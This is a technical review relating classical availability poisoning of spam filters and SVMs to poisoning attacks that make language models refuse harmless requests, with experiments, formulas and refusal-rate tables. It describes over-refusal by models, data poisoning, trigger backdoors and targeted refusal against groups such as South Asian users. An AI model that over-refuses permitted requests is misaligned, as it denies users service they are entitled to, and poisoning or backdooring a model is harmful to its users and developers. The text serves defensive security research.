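# Classical availability and indiscriminate poisoning as precedent for degrading language models

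## What availability poisoning is, and why mass refusal resembles it

Data poisoning means corrupting part of a machine-learning model's training data to change the trained model. Availability poisoning, which many papers call indiscriminate poisoning, makes the model worse on inputs in general, with no chosen target. The term "availability" comes from computer security, where a service is available if legitimate users can get what they came for. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and both were availability attacks. Researchers later turned to image classifiers and, from 2023, to language models that follow instructions.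 Unlike spam filters, these models can become useless by learning to decline harmless requests.

### Training, loss and test accuracy

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input with a label that gives the right class, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the labels. The loss measures how far the outputs are from fitting. One common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training searches for parameters that minimize the average loss over the training data.

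A low training loss proves little by itself because a model can memorise its examples, so developers hold back some labelled data. They use a validation set to make choices during development and a test set at the end to measure test accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly. According to *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), if test accuracy is satisfactory, the user usually assumes that the model will do as well on other data and deploys it.

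Training a model depends on examples that resemble the data it will later be used on. Many organisations lack the time and money to collect and label such examples under controlled conditions, so they get them from the internet, outside vendors or volunteers. Anyone who can contribute to these sources can insert poisoned examples.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses data and never touches the parameters directly, which gives the problem two levels. In the notation of Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, the attacker's task is:

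maximise L(D_v, w′) over D_p, where w′ is the w that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

Here D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the set of poisoned examples the attacker adds, and ∪ combines the two sets. w is any setting of the model's parameters, and w′ is the setting that results from training on the combined data. L(D, w) is the loss of a model with parameters w on a dataset D. D_v is a clean validation set used in place of the test data, which the attacker usually cannot obtain.

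In the formula's inner problem, the developer, acting in good faith, minimises the training loss on clean data plus poison. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison so that the resulting model has the largest possible loss on clean data it has not seen. Lu and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader (here, the attacker) moves first and a follower (the developer) makes the best available reply.

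Without some limit on D_p, the attacker could swamp the clean data. Lu and colleagues set a budget ε, so that the number of poisoned examples equals ε times the number of clean ones. The poison rate, which is the share of *all* training examples that are poisoned, is then ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 1 the poison rate is 50%, and however large the budget, adding examples never brings it to 100%. Some studies instead let the attacker alter the existing training data, often all of it. Lu and colleagues consider that less realistic for an outsider, who would have to break into the developer's database. It better fits an owner who alters data before publishing it so that nobody else can train on it.

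The problem is hard because D_p affects the attacker's result only through w′. To find out whether a small change to one poisoned example helps, the attacker has to work out how it would change the whole course of training, which takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 papers on poisoning in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and concluded that nobody had yet found an indiscriminate attack on deep networks that was at once scalable, effective and practical.

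### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

The survey sorts poisoning into three kinds according to which inputs go wrong afterwards.

A ruined spam filter is an everyday example of indiscriminate poisoning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. The poisoned messages were spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. After training on them, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate messages.

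In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on chosen inputs and normal behaviour everywhere else. Suppose a company floods your inbox with spam that mentions a rival's name. Your filter comes to associate the name with spam, and the rival's offers stop reaching you while the rest of your mail arrives as before. Nelson and colleagues also demonstrated a targeted attack that kept victims from receiving particular emails.

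Backdoor poisoning trains a model to make errors when an input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add later. In one demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but misclassified one with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input.

Cinà and colleagues class indiscriminate poisoning as an availability violation because it denies service to legitimate users. They class targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations, since the system still works for nearly everyone but produces a particular wrong result the attacker wants.

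### Where the attacker gets in

The same survey describes three settings for poisoning. In training from scratch, the developer gathers data, some from sources that may be compromised, and trains a model from random initial parameters. In fine-tuning, the developer takes an already trained model, often made by someone else, and trains it further on newly collected data. In both settings, the attacker has access to part of the data. In outsourced training, the developer gives the data to an outside party and gets back a trained model, so a dishonest contractor controls the entire process.

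Poison that lowers accuracy is of little use to a dishonest contractor, because the customer checks the delivered model on data the contractor has never seen, and a model with poor accuracy fails the check. Indiscriminate attacks could in principle work against fine-tuning, but every one that the survey catalogued in 2022 assumed training from scratch. Language models learn to follow instructions through fine-tuning, so most of the classical evidence comes from a different setting.

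Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model and the training method. This is seldom realistic, but it shows the worst case. A black-box attacker knows much less, and usually trains a substitute model on similar data, computes poison against the substitute and hopes that it also works on the real model. Label flipping, which only gives training examples wrong labels, can work without any knowledge of the model.

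### Instruction tuning, refusal and over-refusal

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, during pretraining, often on trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model writes fluently but follows instructions poorly. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. The response serves as the label, and the loss is high wherever the model gives a low probability to the response's tokens.

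Instruction tuning needs very little data compared with pretraining. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) reports that developers have had good results with about 10,000 conversations. If so few examples can reshape a model's behaviour, a modest number of corrupted ones might too, and some crowd-sourced projects let volunteers contribute anonymously.

Developers want a model to refuse some requests. It should decline to explain how to build a bomb, and if it cannot process images, it should say so when a user asks about a photograph. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests that the model could answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model with strict safety training may refuse because of the violent word.

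Models can over-refuse without any attacker. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and measures it in 21 models whose parameters anyone can download. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky, the rate ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.70% for the Indian model Airavata. The rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 2.80% of those in BOLD, a set drawn from Wikipedia. Models that over-refused more were not generally safer, since over-refusal had almost no correlation with compliance with harmful requests across the 21 models (r = −0.03).

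These are ordinary releases, so a high refusal rate does not prove poisoning. An experimenter has to run the same prompts on the poisoned model and on a clean model that went through the same training, then compare their refusal rates.

### Why refusing harmless requests is a loss of availability

Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack on a generative system as interference that disrupts users' timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality. This definition does not require the model to lose knowledge, so a model that declines to summarise a gas bill has denied its user a service even if it could have written a good summary.

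Some evidence suggests that the knowledge survives. The taxonomy also describes attacks that fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and so recover abilities that safety training had suppressed. Those abilities could not be recovered if learning to refuse had erased them. This evidence concerns refusals that developers trained in deliberately, but it would be odd if learning to refuse from poisoned examples erased much more knowledge.

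Mass refusal closely resembles the failure of the 2008 spam filter, which blocked good mail. That was a false positive, meaning the filter treated something harmless as harmful. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, also describe wrongful refusal as a false positive. They call it a denial of service and include poisoned fine-tuning among the ways to cause it. The official taxonomy is less explicit. It gives "failure to generate helpful outputs" as an example of an availability attack, but under prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads while in use. Its index lists data poisoning as a threat to the availability of generative models, but the examples it discusses are backdoors and targeted changes.

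The main objection to this comparison comes from Shu and colleagues, who ran the first over-refusal experiment. They wrote that their attacker "does not aim to decrease model accuracy on benchmarks", and they distinguished their work from studies at the time that did have that aim. On their account, a well-hidden attack should leave standard benchmark scores almost unchanged. The classical attacker, by contrast, solves the two-level problem in order to cause a large loss on held-out data.

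Whether the formula fits mass refusal depends largely on what D_v contains. If D_v consists of harmless open-ended requests and good answers to them, a model that refuses will give those answers a low probability, so its loss will be high and the formula fits. But a model that would refuse in conversation may still score well if D_v consists of multiple-choice questions, which evaluators often score by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. The resemblance therefore has to be shown for each classical result.

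Poisoning can teach a model to decline nearly everything, only questions about a single subject, or only prompts that contain a trigger, a variant that Zhang and colleagues also considered. Only the first, which affects users across the board, is a candidate for availability poisoning in the strict sense. Shu and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the scope of refusals, describing both a model that frequently declines requests and one that is less helpful in selected situations.

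Availability poisoning can also mean making a model slow. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, tampered with a few training updates so that more of a network's artificial neurons fired on every input. This cancelled nearly all the savings from chips that skip multiplications by zero, while accuracy stayed high. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, put one poisoned example in a fine-tuning set of ten for GPT-4o. When asked to repeat something, the model then generated text up to its limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with about 490 after clean fine-tuning, and the quality of its ordinary answers did not change.

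### What to ask of each classical result

Results about spam filters and image classifiers rest on assumptions that may not hold for a model that answers in free text, so the same questions apply to each result.

An attacker can flip a label only if a correct one exists, and open-ended questions have no single right answer. For image classifiers, a clean-label poison is one whose label a human checker would accept as correct. Shu and colleagues had to loosen this standard for instruction data, requiring only that the response be meaningful and grammatical. A polite refusal easily meets the looser standard, though a checker who asked whether the request deserved an answer would still reject it.

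Availability poisoning may require control of much of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues write that label flipping may take a large percentage of poisoned examples to damage a classifier in general. The clean-label attacks on deep networks that Cinà and colleagues survey alter a high fraction of the training set, which they call very demanding because training data often come from many separate contributors.

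The survey illustrates indiscriminate poisoning with a street-sign classifier, in which the poison rotates the boundary between stop signs and speed limit signs until many signs fall on the wrong side. Free text has no fixed set of classes and no such boundary between answers, but there may be one between answering and refusing. Zhang and colleagues model a safeguard as a classifier with two outputs, safe and unsafe. If a language model decides to refuse in roughly the same way, part of the classical theory could still apply.

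Vassilev and colleagues note that availability poisoning usually shows up in a classifier's standard metrics because the damage is so large. A spam filter's usefulness depends almost entirely on its accuracy, but a language model that has learned to refuse might lose most of its usefulness while its benchmark scores barely change.

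## Experiments that taught models to refuse harmless requests

Shu and colleagues report the first over-refusal experiment in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. The attacker supplied a minority of the training data, used no trigger and singled out no topic, so the experiment closely resembles the classical attacks on spam filters and image classifiers. Two later experiments relaxed these conditions and produced far higher refusal rates.

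### A minority of poisoned answers

Shu and colleagues poisoned three of the OPT models that Meta released in 2022, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. OPT comes without instruction tuning, so they tuned the models themselves on 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4. They drew 5,200 of these examples at random as candidates for poisoning. At a poison rate of 1% they replaced 520 of the answers with refusals, and at 10% they replaced all 5,200. The total number of examples stayed the same, so the poisoned and clean training data differed only in those answers. Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data.

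The refusals came in two versions. In one, every poisoned instruction got the same apologetic sentence, which gave no specific reason. In the other, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a separate refusal, with a reason, for each instruction. The test used 15,011 human-written instructions, which differed considerably from the machine-generated training instructions, so the attack could not succeed just by making a model repeat memorised refusals.

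Refusals are hard to count because a model may apologise and then answer anyway. The researchers first kept only the outputs that contained a stock phrase found in every refusal in the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged whether each one was a refusal and whether it gave reasons. The researchers counted only refusals that gave reasons, which the paper calls informative refusals. They checked the model's judgments by hand and largely agreed with them, though they thought a broader human study could improve them.

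Models trained on data containing model-written refusals generated new excuses for new questions. When asked which US state produces the most pineapples, the clean 1.3B model answered Hawaii, while the version trained on 5% poisoned data answered that it had no access to current data. Some outputs that the judge counted as refusals were closer to heavy hedging. In one, the model wrote that it could not give a personalised answer about photographing stars, then recommended consulting a professional photographer.

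The 1.3B model, the middle of the three sizes, picked up the behaviour fastest. Shu and colleagues do not explain this. In a second attack in the same paper, which trained models to mention a brand name, larger models were more susceptible. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes another instruction-tuning attack in which larger models also seemed easier to poison. Three model sizes are too few to establish that refusal follows a different pattern.

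The poisoned models gave few informative refusals. The paper shows the counts only in a chart whose scale ends at around 400, so even at a 10% poison rate, the most affected model gave informative refusals to no more than about 3% of the test instructions. In a separate test on the 350M model at a 5% poison rate, every version of the attack produced fewer than 100 informative refusals. A user would find such a model slightly less helpful, but it would still answer nearly everything.

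The random choice of instructions to poison may explain the low counts. Nothing about an instruction predicts whether its answer will be a refusal, so at a poison rate of 10% the model can learn at best that any instruction has about a 10% chance of getting one. At test time, the models always chose the most probable next token, so a refusal with a probability of 10% would appear only if its opening words were more probable than those of any helpful answer. This should be rare, though it can happen because helpful answers start in many different ways and refusals in only a few.

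### Did the fixed sentence really work less well?

With the fixed refusal sentence, the number of informative refusals fell as the poison rate rose, but this does not mean that the models refused less. The sentence gave no specific reason, so it did not count as an informative refusal, and the researchers also removed duplicates of it before judging. They did not report how often these models refused in total.

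The paper's coherence scores allow a rough estimate of how often the model gave the fixed refusal. The score uses a language model to measure how close a response is in meaning to its instruction. The clean 1.3B model averaged 0.67, and the version with 10% fixed refusals averaged 0.59. The fixed refusals themselves scored only 0.04, since the sentence never mentions the subject of the instruction. If all the other answers kept their usual coherence, about one answer in eight must have been the fixed sentence. The 6.7B model's scores give nearly the same estimate. This rate is several times the highest possible rate of informative refusals.

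A second measure, MAUVE, compares a model's outputs as a whole with a set of good answers, and higher scores are better. The 6.7B model's score fell from 0.81 to 0.59 with 10% fixed refusals but stayed at 0.80 with model-written ones. Shu and colleagues treat the drop as damage to text quality, which makes the fixed refusals a cruder and more visible attack. But the drop may largely reflect the refusals themselves, so the fixed refusals could have denied users more answers and been the stronger availability attack.

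Shu and colleagues say that the model-written refusals were diverse and depended on context, and that the results suggest this refusal behaviour generalises. Each refusal in the training data gave a reason suited to its instruction, so the model could learn to produce a suitable reason for a question it had never seen. They add that text from one language model is already fairly probable according to another, so fine-tuning can make it more probable without changing much else. This plausibly explains why the excuses were convincing. However, the measurements do not show that varied refusals spread to more questions than a fixed refusal does, because the count left out most of the fixed refusals.

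### What the standard benchmarks registered

The paper's appendix reports benchmark scores for the 1.3B model. At a poison rate of 10% with model-written refusals, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 25.36%, compared with 25.39% for the clean model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick out true statements, the main score was 0.256, compared with 0.252 for the clean model. Neither difference is statistically significant.

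These results seem to confirm that a model can learn to refuse without any effect on its benchmark scores, but they are weak evidence. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The clean model scored about the same, so the benchmark could not have shown a loss of knowledge.

MT-Bench, which uses a stronger model to rate open-ended answers, ought to be more sensitive to refusals. With GPT-4 as the judge, the clean model scored 2.03 and the poisoned one 2.14. However, the researchers also had GPT-4 rate fluent refusals that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the benchmark's questions, and these averaged 4.36, well above the clean OPT model's attempts to answer. Refusing more often would therefore not necessarily have lowered the score of a model this weak.

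### Fine-tuning on refusals alone

Zhang and colleagues assumed the attacker controls the entire fine-tuning set. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which had already been instruction-tuned and safety-trained. In the simplest version, the dataset was ten harmless requests, each followed by a refusal. After training on these examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of the harmless test prompts, which included general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension.

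The higher refusal rate in the paper's introduction, 78% for a ChatGPT model trained on 20 examples, is for prompts containing a trigger, an ordinary-looking sentence added to the request. In the training data, requests with the trigger got refusals and requests without it got normal answers. The exact rate, for GPT-3.5, was 77.8%. Because this is a backdoor, the figure to compare with availability poisoning is 57.4%.

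GPT-4o hardly changed, refusing 2.3% of prompts after the ten-example attack and 12.5% after the attack with a trigger. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that its better reasoning may have protected it. But GPT-4o is vulnerable to some tiny poisoned datasets, as Gao and colleagues' attack on its output length shows.

An attacker with this much control might be an employee of the developer, a company that fine-tunes models for others, or someone who offers a malicious dataset for download. For the first two, an attack without a trigger is easy to detect, as classical availability attacks are in outsourced training, because a customer who tried a handful of prompts would see that the model refused more than half of them.

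The poison rate in the ten-example attack was 100%. Unlike in the test by Shu and colleagues, the fine-tuning data contained no good answers that could have counteracted the refusals. The attack shows how quickly a few refusals can come to dominate GPT-3.5's answers under that condition, but it doesn't show what ten refusals would do among thousands of helpful answers.

### Refusals on chosen topics

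In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tried to use targeted poisoning to make a model refuse questions about one group or topic and answer everything else. Their four targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

The attacker in this study trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that alters a model's behaviour without changing its original parameters. Developers often share adapters on public platforms, and the attacker uploads a poisoned one for others to use. In the main runs, the training set had 10,000 examples: 8,500 ordinary instructions with good answers, 300 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and 1,200 that dealt with the target.

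On Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, refusals on the chosen topics rose steeply with the poison rate:

| Poison rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on chosen topics | 4% | 14% | 40% | 68% | 76% | 84% | 90% |

In the main runs, at the highest poison rate, the model refused only about 2% of prompts on other topics. It scored 4.16 on MT-Bench, on a five-point scale, against 4.18 for a clean model. Three other models, Llama-7B, Llama-13B and Falcon-7B, refused 88% to 90% of prompts on the chosen topics.

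Training lasted 100 epochs, so each poisoned example was used 100 times, compared with three in the OPT experiment. This repetition makes it easier for a model to learn from a small number of examples, and refusal rates might be lower after a more typical amount of training. The two studies' poison rates are therefore not directly comparable.

The refusals were narrow partly because of how Al Mamun and colleagues built the dataset. They included the same questions about other groups, such as women in place of men, and paired them with normal answers, so the model could learn to refuse based on the group rather than the question.

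Refusals spread more to other topics in a second setting, federated learning, where several participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. When two of ten participants supplied poisoned data, the shared model refused 95% of prompts about the Democratic Party and 13% of prompts on other topics. The refusal rate on other topics fell to 2% when the malicious participants also changed the loss function they trained with.

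A narrower target needed less poison. When the researchers targeted only questions about the Democratic Party and healthcare policy, a poison rate of 0.2% led Llama-2-7B to refuse 73% of them. For the broad targets, a poison rate of 1% had produced a refusal rate of only 40%.

These results suggest that the overall poison rate matters less than the share of refusals among training examples that resemble the user's request. In the OPT experiment, about nine in ten instructions of every kind still had a good answer, even at the highest poison rate. In the targeted attack, most of the examples about the chosen group probably ended in a refusal, however rare they were in the dataset as a whole. In the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5, every example ended in a refusal. If this explanation is right, indiscriminate refusal would be much harder to cause than targeted refusal, because the attacker has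 to compete with the good answers on every subject.

Targeted refusal can still completely deny service to the people it affects. Al Mamun and colleagues added a poisoned adapter to a medical chatbot and trained it further on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. With 1% poison, the chatbot refused 23% of medical questions from users who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, and very few of the same questions from other users. Averaging the refusal rate over all users could easily hide this difference.

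### Over-refusal without an attacker

Developers can cause over-refusal by accident. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to ordinary instruction data. This made the models safer, but with more safety examples they also began to reject harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Al Mamun and colleagues followed that paper's recommendation when they limited safety examples to 3% of the training set.

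Every example in such a dataset is correct, and a careful reviewer would approve all the refusals. The model could still learn to over-refuse by generalising from them too broadly.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, investigated which part of a safety example causes the trouble. A typical refusal starts with a stock sentence declining the request and continues with reasons. They took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, mixed them with 1,024 ordinary instructions and trained several models on different versions of the refusals. The test questions came from XSTest and OKTest, two collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. A judge model counted partial refusals and overcautious replies as failures to answer. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

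| Refusals in the training data | XSTest questions answered | OKTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock sentence | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Stock sentence alone | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 60% | 6% |

The training requests were the same in every row, so the differences in how many harmless questions the model answered came from the wording of the refusals alone. With the stock sentence removed, the model answered many more harmless questions but also complied with slightly more harmful requests. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, answering 49% of the XSTest questions when trained on the full refusals and 75% when trained on the reasons alone.

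In Kim and Kim's explanation, a model can learn from a request's meaning or from surface features such as the word "shoot". When the same stock sentence follows many requests with violent words, the model learns to connect those words with the sentence. Giving reasons instead encourages it to attend to what the user wants, especially if the reasons are specific. When the reasons named the requested act, the model answered 80% of the XSTest questions, compared with 66% when they used only general phrases like "such a request".

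This seems to conflict with Shu and colleagues' finding that reasoned refusals spread to new questions and a fixed refusal sentence did not, largely because their measure excluded refusals without reasons. The training data also differed. Kim and Kim's refusals followed only harmful requests, so good reasons could help the model tell these apart from harmless ones. In the OPT experiment, the refusals followed random harmless requests, and the reasons were excuses that could not help the model learn which requests to refuse.

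Kim and Kim also provide better evidence than the OPT experiment that benchmarks can miss over-refusal, because their Llama models had real abilities to lose. The model that answered 39% of the XSTest questions averaged 54.08 on six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, slightly higher than the 53.25 averaged by the model that answered 71%. The XSTest questions are deliberately tricky, however, so these models would presumably refuse everyday requests far less often.

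### Why refusal may be easy to teach

Safety training already teaches a model to refuse, so an attacker who wants it to refuse harmless requests only has to make it refuse more often. Al Mamun and colleagues add that refusing depends largely on the first few tokens. Once a response opens with an apology, the rest tends to follow without further training. Teaching a model to give a new kind of answer, by contrast, means changing its whole output.

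They express this idea mathematically with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose that a model refuses a certain prompt with probability p, and that the attacker wants to raise this to α. The smallest change to the model's output probabilities that achieves this has a divergence of:

D(α‖p) = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p))

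If the attacker wants a refusal rate of 90% (α = 0.9), the divergence is about 3.8 for a model that already refuses 1% of the time and about 8.0 for one that refuses 0.01% of the time. A model that refuses more often at the start therefore has to change less.

If the attacker wants a new kind of answer, such as invented news stories, the same formula applies, with p as the starting probability of answers of that kind. Changing which of those answers are most likely takes additional work. An attacker who wants refusals can skip this work, since any of the refusals the model already tends to produce will do.

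The paper claims that refusal is the smaller change if either it starts out at least as probable as the new answers or the additional cost is above zero. The second condition is not enough by itself. If refusal starts at a probability of 0.01% and the new answers at 1%, refusal is the larger change unless the additional cost exceeds about 4.1. The argument therefore depends on the model already being more likely to refuse the prompt than to give the answers the attacker wants. That is a reasonable assumption for a model with safety training, but it may not hold for every harmless prompt.

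Al Mamun and colleagues also tested the idea on Llama-2-7B. They trained it on 100 prompts paired with refusals, and separately on the same prompts paired with answers the model was unlikely to give. Learning the refusals produced a lower training loss and required smaller parameter changes.

This agrees with the theory, but refusals also resemble one another much more than other answers do, and repetitive text is easy to learn anyway. Some of the paper's results suggest that earlier safety training is not essential. Meta released the original Llama-7B without any, and it still learned to refuse 87.75% of prompts on the chosen topics. It could learn to refuse only from the 300 safety examples and the poisoned refusals in its fine-tuning data. OPT also had no safety training, although its instruction data contained some ordinary refusals.

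Another possible reason is that in many chat models, a single direction in the internal activations can turn refusal on or off. Later work, however, found a more complicated structure that differs between models.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The models in the three poisoning experiments are old. OPT dates from 2022, Llama-2 from 2023, and the newest, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. Developers have since changed their models and their refusal training, so the percentages are not estimates for current commercial systems.

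More recent work covers parts of the question. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes false refusal as a side effect of safety fine-tuning. It gives the example of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which declined a harmless XSTest prompt although no one had attacked the model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes a defence and includes attacks that induce refusal, but these attacks pair the refusals with instructions that contain a trigger.

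Academic researchers also tend to work with small models that they can train themselves. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) compares published attacks and defences under the same conditions, mainly on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model from 2025. Its experiments ran on two consumer graphics cards. Results on these models are more up to date than results on OPT, but they still fall far short of a test of the largest systems.

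The few direct comparisons between older and newer models have given mixed results. GPT-4o resisted the attack that made GPT-3.5 refuse most prompts. But when Al Mamun and colleagues used a poison rate of 2%, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 72% of prompts on the chosen topics, slightly more than the 68% for Llama-2-7B.

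## Label flipping and its counterpart in instruction data

Most of the refusal experiments replaced the answers in the training data with refusals and left the instructions unchanged. Label flipping similarly replaces a classifier's correct training labels with wrong ones and leaves the inputs unchanged. Theorists were already studying how much damage bad training examples can do in the 1980s, so label flipping is a good case for testing whether results about classifiers also hold for refusals.

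### Why chosen flips do more harm than random ones

Suppose the word "prize" occurs in 12 of a spam filter's training emails, 10 of them spam and 2 legitimate. A filter that goes by the majority treats the word as a sign of spam. If an attacker relabels 5 of the spam emails as legitimate, the counts become 5 spam and 7 legitimate, and the filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate email.

Now suppose careless labelling flips 5% of all labels at random. On average, this changes 0.6 of the 12 emails' labels. Reversing the verdict would take at least five flips among the ten spam emails, which has a chance of about 6 in 100,000. Random flips can also offset one another, since some relabel legitimate emails as spam.

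In a training set of 2,000 emails, the attacker's five flips change 0.25% of the labels. Random flipping at 5% changes about 100 labels but almost never reverses this word. An attacker who chose which 100 labels to flip could reverse 20 such words, even if no two of them appeared in the same email.

### The spam filter attack

The 2008 attack on SpamBayes reversed the meaning of words without flipping any labels. SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

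score(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word. If the two totals are about equal, the score is simply the share of spam among the emails with that word. Relabelling five emails would lower the score of "prize" from 0.83 to about 0.42. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so in practice the word would stop counting, and a sixth flip would make it evidence of legitimate mail. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words slightly towards a default value, which makes little difference here.)

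Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled only the words of the emails it sent, not their labels, and that every attack email would be labelled as spam. These labels were correct, because the emails were spam.

The formula shows why this works. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, a word that occurs in ten legitimate emails and no spam has a score of 0. Training on 101 attack emails that contain the word raises its score to 0.91, while a word that occurs in 500 legitimate emails would only reach 0.17. The attack therefore works best on uncommon words, and an attacker who doesn't know which ones the victim's mail will contain can include them all.

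In the experiment, each attack email contained 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups. With 101 of these emails in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A list of 98,568 dictionary words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

The poison rate of 1% understates how much of the data the attacker controlled. At 2%, the attack emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so the attacker had written more than 85% of the text. The same problem arises with instruction data. A long response contributes many more tokens to training than a short one, so a poison rate measured in examples may differ greatly from one measured in tokens.

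### Label flips against support vector machines

Support vector machines were among the standard classifiers before deep learning. They separate two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the training examples on both sides. A linear kernel produces a flat boundary, while a radial basis function (RBF) kernel produces one that can curve around small groups of examples.

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker can subvert support vector machines by altering the training labels. It also proposed a defence that corrects the classifier's table of similarities between training examples. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) reported that this correction helped against random label flips, but that flips chosen by an attacker still greatly harmed the classifier.

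Their attack, ALFA, searches for a set of flipped labels that the original classifier fits badly but a newly trained classifier can fit well. There are more than 7 × 10^30 ways to choose even 20 flips among 300 examples, too many to check, so ALFA finds an approximate answer. In a test on artificial data with an RBF kernel, flipping 20 chosen labels among 100 training examples raised the error rate from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

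The researchers then used ten real datasets and measured how many labels an attacker has to flip before the classifier does no better than guessing, which means an error rate of 50%. They compared ALFA with random flips and with two simple rules, flipping the examples nearest to the boundary or those furthest from it. With 200 training examples, the averages over the ten datasets were:

| Which labels the attacker flips | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
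|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary | 71% | 63% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27% | 11% |

Carefully choosing which labels to flip, rather than flipping at random, cut the number of flips needed by about a third with the linear kernel and by more than half with the RBF kernel. With the linear kernel, though, flipping the clearest examples worked about as well as ALFA. Flipping examples near the boundary was less effective than flipping at random, because a support vector machine tolerates some errors there.

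These classifiers were trained on very little data, and some were weak to begin with. On one dataset, randomly flipping 6.6% of the labels reduced the RBF classifier to guessing, so it probably wasn't far from guessing before the attack. With the RBF kernel, the average share of labels that ALFA needed to flip also rose with the amount of training data, from 8% with 100 examples to about 13% with 300.

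*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a follow-up by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), describes the attacker's goal as denial of service, which makes label flipping an availability attack. The paper assumes the attacker knows the system and all its training data, which few real attackers do. But it gives a realistic example of how an attacker could change labels, in which anyone with an account can mislabel their own mail to mislead a spam filter that learns from users' feedback.

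### The Kearns–Li limit

These experiments tested particular attacks on particular classifiers, but Kearns and Li (1993) proved a limit for all learners in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. No learner can guarantee an error rate below e if an adversary controls at least e/(1 + e) of the training examples. To guarantee 90% accuracy, for example, a developer has to keep the adversary's share below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

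The proof constructs two situations that produce the same training data. Suppose a spam filter has to decide between two rules. Rule A classifies newsletters as spam and invoices as legitimate, and rule B does the reverse. The rules agree on all other mail, and the disputed kinds make up 10% of genuine spam and 10% of genuine legitimate mail.

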